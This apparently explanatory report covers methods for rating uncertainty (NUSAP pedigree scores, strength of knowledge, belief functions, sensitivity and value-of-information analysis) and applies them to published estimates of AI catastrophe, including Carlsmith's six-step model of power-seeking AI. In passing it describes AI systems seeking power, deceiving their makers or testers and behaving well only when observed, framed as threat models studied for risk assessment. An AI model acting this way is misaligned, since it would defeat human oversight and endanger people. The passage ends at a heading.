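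In 2003 RIVM's environmental branch and Utrecht University published guidance on assessing and communicating uncertainty. It starts with a short checklist and directs analysts to more detailed questions and a catalogue of methods. They must consider, for example, who framed the problem and whether the available knowledge is good enough for the question. By 2008 the agency was still not using the guidance fully in every project. Van der Sluijs and colleagues report that the agency's communication about uncertainty had improved, but two of the five worked there and several had helped to write the guidance. The agency, by then called PBL, issued a second edition after what its *Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* calls a decade of fruitful use.

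### Five parts of a number

The catalogue includes NUSAP, a notation that the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz published in 1990. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. PBL's *Goals and use* explains each part. The numeral need not be exact, so "a million" does not mean a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. The unit may include a date, as with prices. The spread is the usual range or margin of error. The assessment is a judgement such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". It covers systematic errors, which people can often estimate well only in retrospect, such as the wrong viscosity of air in Millikan's experiment.

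Pedigree describes how someone produced the number. Experts score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria, using a matrix that says in words what each score means. For measurements of emissions, three of the criteria are these:

| Score | Data | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Controlled experiments, many direct measurements | Best practice in an established field | Checked against independent measurements over a long period |
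| 3 | Field data, few direct measurements | Reliable and common, or best practice in a young field | Checked against closely related measurements over a shorter period |
| 2 | Indirect measurements or model results | Acceptable, but experts disagree on its reliability | Checked against measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect check |
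| 0 | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

The Kansas laboratory's 2012 risk assessment used a mask failure rate of 2.5%, which the analysts got by dividing a measured 25% by ten. A strict rater might give the data 1 (the final figure came from a rule of thumb), the method 1 and the validation 0. The usual measure of strength is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum, here 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. In NUSAP the entry could read: 2.5; per cent of uses; studies range from 25% to 75%; optimistic; pedigree 1, 1, 0.

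Another rater might score the data 2, because the starting point was a measurement, and the validation 1, because a second study of masks existed. The strength would then be 33%. But the second study found a failure rate of around 75%, which contradicts the assumption. A rater who takes the validation column literally gives credit for a comparison whether or not it supports the number.

The full matrix also includes a score for how closely the measured quantity matches the one the analyst needs. For example, data on New Orleans residents cleaning up after a hurricane are an imperfect substitute for data on trained laboratory workers.

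When several experts score an input, PBL recommends showing their lowest and highest scores on each criterion instead of averaging them. On a diagram, the area up to the lowest scores is green, the area between the lowest and highest scores is amber, and the rest is red. A reader can then see whether the experts agreed that the evidence was poor or disagreed about it. Six experts rated one input to an energy model in this way.

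### Pedigree against influence

A badly founded input does little harm if it hardly affects the result. NUSAP's diagnostic diagram therefore plots each input's strength against its influence, meaning its contribution to the spread of the model's output. The four corners call for different responses:

| | Small influence | Large influence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | No action needed | Report the spread, which mostly reflects real variation |
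| Weak evidence | Tolerable for now | Improve this input first |

*The importance of uncertainty*, a textbook chapter, describes pedigree ratings for fifteen inputs to an estimate of the vapours that paint gives off. The best-founded input reached 80% of the maximum score. One of the two weakest was the assumed share of volatile compounds in imported paint, which showed the researchers where they lacked knowledge. They could fill that gap by measuring samples of the paint, but for a risk such as an engineered pandemic, the diagram may point to an input that nobody knows how to improve.

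Another weakness of the diagram is that its measure of influence comes from the model itself. In the Kansas assessment, worker mistakes and ordinary breakdowns made up only about one twenty-first of the calculated risk. If masks failed 25% of the time instead of 2.5%, that part could grow tenfold at most, raising the total by no more than 43%, so the mask assumption would have landed near the tolerable corner. But the assessment exaggerated the figure for natural hazards. If that figure was 20 times too high, then once it was corrected, the same change in the masks could multiply the total by up to 5.5. The analysts would have rated the mask figure correctly, but its place on the diagram would still have led them to leave it alone.

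### Strength of knowledge in Norway

Dutch analysts rate the inputs to a calculation. Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has argued for also judging the knowledge behind the final probability. He wrote that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk", and he would replace it with uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) quotes that line with approval.

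In 2015 Norway's petroleum regulator changed its definition of risk from one based on probabilities and consequences to "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainties". Under the new definition, analysts can still report probabilities, but a probability alone does not describe the risk. In a later memorandum, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (2018) told companies to consider uncertainty before making decisions and to make their operations robust to surprises. The industry adopted similar language. Offshore Norge's *Black Swans*, to which Aven was a key contributor, tells oil and gas companies that a probability depends on the strength of the knowledge behind it.

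Aven and his colleague Roger Flage proposed simple criteria for strength of knowledge in 2009:

| | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broadly agree | Disagree |
| Understanding | Good, with models that predict accurately enough | Poor, with no models or models that predict badly |

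Knowledge is strong only if it meets every relevant condition in the first column, and weak if it meets any in the second. Anything else is medium. The Kansas estimate of 1 in 46,000 a year would rate as weak on every row. It treated failures as independent, there were few comparable laboratories to draw on, its reviewers rejected it, and nobody had validated the model.

Agreement among experts is the most doubtful criterion. The specialists who in 2012 underestimated how much ice sheets could melt shared a gap in their knowledge, and experts in a field can agree because they all read the same few papers.

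### Equal probabilities and different decisions

Suppose two companies each face a 5% yearly chance of having their customer records stolen, at an average cost of $27m. A safeguard that would prevent every theft costs $1m a year. Each company's expected loss is $1.35m a year, so both should buy the safeguard.

The first company bases its 5% on the records of a thousand similar firms. The second relies on specialists who think 1%, 5% and 9% equally plausible. If the true figure is 1%, the expected loss is only $0.27m, and the safeguard wastes $0.73m a year. A study that revealed the true figure before the purchase would prevent that waste one time in three. Its value of information, the expected gain from learning the figure before deciding, is therefore about $0.24m for each year the safeguard would run. The second company should consider paying for the study, but it would be worth almost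 nothing to the first.

Weak knowledge also matters when one mistake affects many sites. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 oil platforms, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a blowout. If that rate is well established and the accidents are independent, the chance of three or more blowouts in a year is about 1 in 6,700. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all the platforms share a design fault that raises the rate to 1 in 100, and that blowouts practically never happen without the fault. Each platform's probability is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of three or more blowouts is about 1 in 126, so the regulator would need far more rescue and clean-up capacity.

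Both examples support Aven's view that a single probability can leave out something a decision-maker needs. They also support Kaplan and Garrick, who would have shown the difference as a family of curves. Neither the $0.24m nor the 1 in 126 could have been calculated from the label "weak", because both required someone to say how likely each possible rate was. The label is most useful when nobody can defend even a rough judgment of those likelihoods.

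In a single decision with no chance to learn more, a well-founded 5% and a guessed 5% lead to the same choice under expected loss. Someone who would still spend more on the guessed risk is being more cautious because of their values. That may be reasonable, but *Contributions to risk management*, a thesis from Stavanger, warns that safety measures do not always work as intended and can have offsetting effects, so the weight given to caution may not suit the decision.

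### Disputes over the ratings

A rating is itself a judgement, and adding up scores raises the same problem as the scores in a risk matrix. Scores of 4, 4 and 0 give an input a strength of 67%, and so do 3, 3 and 2, although the first input has never been checked. Aven and Flage's rule avoids this, because one bad score is enough to rate the knowledge as weak. But almost every estimate of a catastrophe then gets the same rating, so a regulator comparing such estimates would learn little from it.

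PBL concedes that scoring is partly subjective, that the choice of experts can bias it, and that users have no settled guidelines or quality assurance system. It recommends clear wording and several raters. It also says the method suits only simple calculations with few inputs. Six experts scoring 300 inputs on four criteria, for example, would produce 7,200 scores. However, PBL doubts that any method can analyse the uncertainty of a complicated model effectively.

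Some evidence suggests that pedigree scores contain information. Ecoinvent, a database on the environmental effects of products, converts them into estimates of how uncertain a figure is when the data do not show it directly. Andreas Ciroth and colleagues recalculated these conversions from empirical data. PRé Sustainability's *Improved pedigree matrix approach for ecoinvent* concludes that the matrix can be a reasonable basis for estimating uncertainty. But ecoinvent's figures describe industrial processes, many of them measurable, so the result is of little help in judging how far off a guess about an unprecedented attack might be. It also does not show whether two raters would score the same input alike. Researchers could test that by giving the same inputs to separate panels, as they did with whole risk analyses in the gas-release exercises.

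Analysts may also choose ratings to suit the result they want. No agreed rule turns a rating into a decision, but a regulator could, for instance, require an estimate based on weak knowledge to fall ten times further below the legal limit. A company would then have a reason to call its knowledge strong. The Kansas analysts described optimistic values as conservative, and they might well have given those values good scores. Reviewers can guard against this by disputing written scores. A validation score is easier to dispute than most because a reviewer can ask the analyst to name the comparison behind it.

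### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Pedigree ratings add a comment to a probability without changing it. Another approach changes the mathematics so that ignorance need not be expressed as a probability. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed this for AI risk in May 2026. He argues that ignorance matters far more than randomness in this field. For example, researchers may find that a model keeps up a deception 85% of the time in a test, without knowing when it would deceive anyone outside the test or how society would respond.

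Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one face has a star, and at most 4/6, because two faces do not. He calls the lower bound Belief and the upper bound Plausibility. Someone who assumed that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

Both terms come from the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory. An expert divides a total of 1 between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Then

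Belief = C, and Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N.

For the die, C, N and I are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In ordinary probability theory, evidence that supports a claim to degree 0.8 also supports its denial to degree 0.2. Here the remaining 0.2 can stay unassigned. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the jury has a Belief of 80% in the suspect's guilt but no evidence of innocence.

Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability using C ÷ (C + N). An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, who claims to know everything relevant, would give a 25% chance of catastrophe, and so would an expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, who claims to know almost nothing. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. Two people can also have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, but state probabilities of 0.1% and 25% if the first has much more evidence against it.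 Their disagreement would be about the case for safety, but a policymaker who heard only the two probabilities would not know that.

However, the conversion depends on the assumption that ignorance should be divided in the same proportion as the evidence. Dividing it equally would raise the probability of a star from 33% to 42%, and the second expert's probability of catastrophe from 25% to almost 50%. In the second expert's case, ignorance makes up 99.6% of the total, so the rule for dividing it determines nearly the whole answer.

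Analysts face more such choices when they combine experts. Lohn takes one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If everything else is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If each is certain of safety to the extent of the remainder, they contradict each other with a weight of

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Yager's rule counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what is left. An analyst can also treat the experts as only 30% reliable, which counts most of what they say as ignorance. If they formed their views from the same articles, the second opinion adds no new evidence, so the analyst should look for a compromise by logarithmic pooling.

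| How the analyst reads the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, 30% reliable, same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

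The same two statements therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Asking each expert for all three numbers would settle how to read the remainder, but not which rule to use. Dempster's rule can also give absurd results. In an example from computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. The rule discards everything the doctors disagree on and gives the tumour 100%.

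Lohn acknowledges that these varied and sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", perhaps less accurately than with probabilities, which they have more practice estimating. His main aim is clearer communication. He would have policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The two answers are more informative than the label "weak knowledge", which does not show which side lacks evidence.

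Lohn expects that high Plausibility may prompt stronger action on AI. High Plausibility alone should not, because any danger that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility of 100%. Belief and Plausibility together also do not always settle what to do. In the earlier example of a $2m safeguard against a $500m loss, the purchase made sense if the chance of the loss was at least 0.4%. A board told that Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility 99.7% cannot tell whether the chance is that high. It would have to choose a probability anyway, follow a rule such as guarding against the worst case, or pay for more evidence first.

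## A six-step estimate of AI catastrophe and the inputs that decide it

A single probability of AI catastrophe gives a critic little to examine. Splitting it into steps shows where people disagree, but each step adds an input that may be impossible to check. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith released the best-known estimate of this kind in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

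### Six probabilities multiplied together

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them succeed, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion. These are the "strategic systems" in the table. Each probability assumes all earlier steps have happened. The last column gives the answers of a panel of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, whom Open Philanthropy paid in 2023 to consider the same steps.

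| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
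| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and said he used them because phrases like "significant risk" would make disagreement less productive. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new figures for the steps. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that the original inputs are now mainly of historical interest.

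Small changes to the steps compound. If Carlsmith had given each of the first five steps 10 percentage points more and the last one 100%, the product would have been 12.7%. If he had given all six steps 10 points less, it would have been 1.6%. Raising the 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the 40% figures to 46% is enough to move the result from 5% to just over 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Giving only the 5% figure would be false precision, but Carlsmith also published how much his estimate varied.

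The steps also show where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed. Combined, the superforecasters' answers to the first three steps put the probability of dangerous systems at twice Carlsmith's estimate, but their answers to the last three put the probability that such systems end in catastrophe about 50 times lower than his. The totals alone might have suggested that the superforecasters doubted the technology. Part of the gap concerns whether a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, which is largely an ethical question that no event could settle.

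The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, yet their overall estimate was 1%. The product of medians can differ from the median of the individual products, but the gap may also reflect a bias that Carlsmith acknowledged. People often hesitate to give very high probabilities, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Someone who says 80% for every step gets 51% after three steps, 26% after six and 7% after twelve. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he chose those figures to be consistent with the first set, so they are not an independent check. He also noted that catastrophe could happen without all six steps, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

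### "Dissolving" the risk

Carlsmith multiplied one probability for each step, but in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, replaced these with distributions. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates asked them to estimate the risk assuming that someone invents human-level AI, with no 2070 deadline and excluding deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%, fairly close to the 23.2% that respondents gave when asked for the total directly.

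Bates then simulated the disagreement by drawing each step's answer from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, just over half of the products were below 3%, while about one in 20 were at least 50%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, less than a tenth of 18.7%.

The products cluster near zero because a single low answer makes the whole product small. If one step has a 10% chance, the product cannot exceed 10%, because no other step can have a chance above 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where this risk is low, and that people who study AI risk had overestimated it because they reason badly about skewed distributions.

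The cluster is real, but the 1.6% depends on an unusual kind of average. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which means converting each product to odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. The simple average of the same 5,000 products was about 9.6%.

The simple average of possible probabilities is the right one for weighing expected losses. Suppose a company thinks its yearly chance of a $100m loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. The simple average is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.6%. A $5m safeguard that prevents the loss is worth buying at 10%, where the expected loss is $10m, but not at 1.6%, where it is $1.6m. Across 1,000 such companies, half with each level of risk, buying the safeguard would cost $5bn, and refusing it would lead to about $10bn of losses. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when an analyst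 combines several people's forecasts of the same event, and it has done well in comparisons of forecasting methods.

Bates had also used geometric means to average the answers to each step, which raises the average for steps that most people think likely. Answers of 50% and 99%, for example, average to 91% this way, compared with 74.5% for a simple average. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore reflects geometric means both raising the estimates for the steps and lowering the total. Simple averages throughout would give about 9.6%, with or without a simulation.

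### The interactive model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built Carlsmith's steps into an online model and described it in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users can enter their own six probabilities, compare them with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and choose how much weight to give broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology. They can also add uncertainty around each step and see how the result changes.

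Adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, which reproduces Bates's effect. But the mean hardly moves. The reason is a standard identity for any two uncertain quantities x and y:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y).

E stands for the mean and cov stands for the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. If the steps are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain the steps are. The median falls because most outcomes become smaller while a few become much larger.

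The same uncertainty raises the median risk if the six steps lead to survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if six things go right, with the same six probabilities. The chance of survival is then 5%. Adding the uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival to 0.75%, which raises the median risk from 95% to 99.25%. Since uncertainty can lower or raise the median risk depending on how the steps are described, there is good reason not to base a decision on the median.

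Bates borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no sign of alien civilisations. The effect is genuine there because the question is what share of possible worlds have no other civilisations, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe is an average over possible worlds. For example, if the galaxy is equally likely to hold no other civilisations or a million, the average is half a million, but the chance that we are alone is still 50%.

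### When the steps are linked

Both Bates's simulation and the interactive model treat uncertainty about each step as independent. Suppose instead that there are two equally credible experts. The optimist gives every step 30% and the pessimist gives every step 90%. Mixing their answers at random produces a mean of 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Keeping each expert's answers together produces

(0.3⁶ + 0.9⁶) ÷ 2 = 26.6%.

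Bates responded to this objection by comparing the two approaches on the survey. Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3% and the simple mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. Bates thought an error of that size was tolerable when the estimates spanned several orders of magnitude, and found that most of the correlation involved the difficulty of building safe AI. But the difference changed the conclusion for the contest that prompted the essay. The sponsor's own estimate was 15%, so a simple mean of 9.6% is a reason to lower it, while one of 17.3% is not.

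Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why those answers are linked. If some respondents are just gloomy and give high figures for everything, mixing answers across respondents removes some of that bias. But others may give high figures because they believe AI systems will learn to deceive their makers, which would make the systems harder to test and to stop. In that case the link is part of their argument, and mixing the answers removes it. A survey that collects only probabilities cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

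The essay won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% shows how uncertain the overall estimate is, but not which step is responsible. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) calls measuring the uncertainty in a result "uncertainty analysis" and tracing that uncertainty to particular inputs "sensitivity analysis", though economists often use "sensitivity analysis" for both.

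The usual procedure is to change one input while holding the others at their central values, then draw the effects as bars in a tornado diagram, with the longest at the top. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) warns that this procedure cannot detect curved relationships or effects that appear only when several inputs change together.

Varying one input at a time can miss the effect of two safeguards failing together. Suppose an AI developer has two safeguards, either of which would stop a catastrophe, and the analyst's central assumption is that both work. Switching off either one alone changes nothing because the other still works, so the tornado diagram shows no effect for either, although a failure of both would be catastrophic. Varying one input at a time also leaves most combinations untested. If six inputs each run from −1 to 1, with a central value of zero, every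 point the analyst tries lies inside a ball that fills only 8% of the possible space.

A variance-based index avoids this by letting everything vary at once. For an input X and an output Y, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y).

The analyst fixes X at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every value of X. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the output's total variance. If the index is 1, X alone determines the output.

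Suppose the developer's two safeguards each have an independent 10% chance of failing, and catastrophe occurs only if both fail. Counting catastrophe as 1 and safety as 0, the variance of the outcome is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Once we know whether one safeguard has failed, the expected outcome is either 0 or 0.1, which has a variance of 0.0009. Each safeguard's first-order index is therefore 0.0009 / 0.0099, or 9%. The remaining 82% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two. Each safeguard's total-effect index, which includes this interaction, is 91%.

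The same calculation applies to Carlsmith's product. Suppose the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points for each of the first five steps and 5 for the last, and is independent across all six. The final column shows the result if the analyst is more certain about the loss of power and gives that step a standard deviation of 5 points too.

| Step | Total risk if this step alone rises 10 points | Share of variance | Share if surer about loss of power |
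|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic systems feasible | 5.9% | 11% | 16% |
| Strong incentives | 5.8% | 7% | 11% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 6.4% | 28% | 42% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 5.9% | 11% | 16% |
| Humanity loses power | 6.4% | 28% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 5.4% (rises to 100%) | under 1% | under 1% |

The loss of power falls from joint first to fifth only because the analyst is more confident about it. People's ranges tend to be too narrow, so the index can direct attention away from an input because someone was overconfident about it.

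Variance is also a poor summary for anyone who worries about the tail. Suppose an unknown input determines whether a company will lose exactly $10m or face a 10% chance of losing $100m. The expected loss is $10m either way, so the first-order index is zero, but a board would very much like to know which it faces. Some importance measures therefore compare whole distributions. One, which the statistician Emanuele Borgonovo proposed in 2007, takes this form for a list of separate outcomes:

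δ = average over x of ½ Σ |P(y) − P(y | x)|.

δ measures how far learning the input would shift the probabilities of all the outcomes, on a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1. If the two possibilities in the example are equally likely, δ is 0.5.

*sensobol* (2021), which describes software for calculating variance-based sensitivity indices, reports that most analysts still test models by changing one input at a time. It attributes this to a lack of skills and awareness, and to reluctance to face the "destructive honesty" of the variance-based method, which may reveal too much uncertainty for the model to guide policy. An organisation that wants a confident answer therefore has a reason to choose the weaker one-at-a-time test.

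### The value of information in a release decision

An input can change a model's output greatly without changing what anyone should do. Value of information measures only what affects the decision. For perfect information about X,

value = E[best expected result after learning X] − best expected result now.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an AI system. Release brings a benefit of 10, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and waiting is worth 0. The developer has 80% credence that the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% and 20% credence that it is 5%. The average chance is

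0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.16%,

so release is worth 10 − 11.6 = −1.6, and waiting is better.

If the developer learned the chance was 0.2%, it would release, for an expected gain of 10 − 2 = 8. If it learned the chance was 5%, it would wait, because release would have an expected value of −40. Learning the answer is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, more than half of the benefit of release.

Now suppose the benefit is equally likely to be 9 or 11. Release is then worth −2.6 or −0.6. The developer should wait in either case, so a perfect market study would be worth nothing.

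Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a safety test wrongly fails 10% of the low-risk systems and passes a share m of the high-risk ones. If the developer releases whatever passes, the test is worth

0.8 × 0.9 × 8 − 0.2 × m × 40 = 5.76 − 8m.

A test that misses 10% of dangerous systems is worth about 5.0, one that misses half is worth 1.8, and one that misses 72% or more is worth nothing. The test's value depends on its miss rate, which is hard to measure if dangerous systems are rare or behave well when observed. The formula shows how much the developer should pay to learn the risk, but it doesn't show whether any study could reveal that risk.

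Calculating the value of learning one input at a time can also mislead. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the harm from a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000. If the developer learned only that the chance of catastrophe was 0.2%, the expected harm would be 11 and it would still wait. If it learned only that the harm was 1,000, release would be worth −1.6 and it would also wait. Neither fact has any value alone because neither would change the decision. Learning both inputs is worth 3.2, because there is a 40% chance that both are favourable, in which case release is worth 8.

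### Whether organisations measure the wrong inputs

Hubbard claims that organisations tend to measure most carefully the inputs with the least information value, a pattern he calls the measurement inversion. He found it by calculating information values in his clients' business cases, many of them for software projects. Clients had often estimated development costs in detail but paid little attention to whether people would use the software or whether the project might be cancelled. Those two questions usually mattered more.

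The release example fits the claim, since a company would find it easier to study its market than its chance of causing a catastrophe, but the example is invented, so it isn't evidence. The Kansas laboratory is a real case that partly fits. The Department of Homeland Security analysed 142 events but had little basis for its rates of human error, and different rates could have changed the result greatly.

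Hubbard's evidence has a weakness, because measuring something well reduces the value of measuring it again. If a company has already measured its development costs well, their information value will be low because the earlier work succeeded, not because it was wasted. A fair test would calculate information values before anyone measured anything, in organisations that had not hired Hubbard.

Bates's survey suggests that one of the most informative questions about AI risk is whether humanity could stop an AI system that had begun to seek power. Bates compared simulated worlds with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%, and thought researchers had neglected this question. Self-described experts put the chance of failing to stop such a system at 76%, against 57% for all respondents. This difference explains about 60% of the gap between the two groups' total risk estimates.

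But an informative question has value only if some decision depends on the answer. Bates also wrote that most measures against AI risk that were worth their cost before the essay would still be worth it afterward. For those measures, learning whether the risk is high or low would have no value. It would have value for expensive choices that make sense only if the risk is high, such as giving up much of AI's economic benefit. Hubbard's claim is plausible for AI, but nobody has confirmed it by comparing what researchers study with what particular decisions require.

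### What both tools take for granted

Sensitivity analysis and value-of-information analysis examine only what a model includes, so they can't reveal what it leaves out. At a workshop on the interactive model, participants doubted that every route to catastrophe would involve $1 trillion of damage. For example, people might hand power to AI systems gradually and legally. If routes outside the six steps have an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the total probability rises from 5.1% to 9.9%.

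Leaving out a consequence can also reverse a decision. The release example gives waiting a value of zero. If waiting would let a less careful competitor release first, with an expected loss of 3 for the developer, then releasing, at −1.6, becomes the better choice. An analyst who varied only the benefit and the risk would miss this.

The results also depend on the developer's initial credences:

| Credence that the risk is 0.2%, not 5% | Better choice now | Value of learning the risk |
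|---|---|---|
| 10% | wait | 0.8 |
| 50% | wait | 4.0 |
| 80% | wait | 6.4 |
| 90% | release | 4.0 |
| 99% | release | 0.4 |

The choice switches to release when the developer's credence passes 83.3%. A developer that wanted to release could justify doing so by raising its credence from 80% to 84%. The Kansas and banking models were open to motivated inputs in the same way.

Analysts can reduce the problem by trying several structures and several sets of credences. The plan for the interactive model was to treat conflicting models as competing experts, but only Carlsmith's had been built in detail. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) extends variance-based methods to cases where the analyst has several candidate distributions for the inputs. These methods still cover only the alternatives someone has thought of.

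Some conclusions hold across a wide range of credences. In the original release example, learning whether the benefit is 9 or 11 is worth at most 0.5, whatever the developer believes about the risk. Learning the risk is worth more than 0.5 for any credence between about 7% and 98%. Two people who disagree about whether to release the system could therefore agree to study its risk before studying its market.

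## Public probabilities of human extinction from AI

Carlsmith gave readers six inputs they could dispute, but most public estimates of AI risk are single numbers. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed publicly that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said members of Congress needed to hear them.

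Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, but he worried about AI using its abilities to build a smarter version of itself. A former British minister cited his comments in a letter calling for an international treaty. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give the next generation of aircraft a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

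### Extinction and "really, really badly"

Journalists and forecasters have compared Hubinger's figure with others that measure different things. In September 2025 an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports his answer as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The quoted answer does not mention extinction or a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

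*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and a 10% chance when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Neither question was limited to extinction or to ten years. The two answers also conflict, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The difference must come from the wording or from who answered.

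| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none given | 25% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2022 | extinction or similarly severe outcome | none given | 5% |
| AI specialists in a tournament, 2022 | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
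| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| Four language models, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% |

The last four rows come from Forecasting Research Institute projects. Some rows can be compared even though they define the outcome differently. If AI killed everyone by 2036, that would also count as a catastrophe by 2050, so someone who gives the catastrophe a 2% chance cannot consistently give extinction by 2036 a higher one. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least five times the typical panellist's. Amodei's 25% is consistent with almost any chance of extinction up to 25%.

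News reports can also make it unclear which event a probability refers to. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw a 20% chance, within five years, of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions". AI could gain such capabilities without harming anyone, so a reader can't tell how much of the 20% refers to deaths.

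### The case against the numbers

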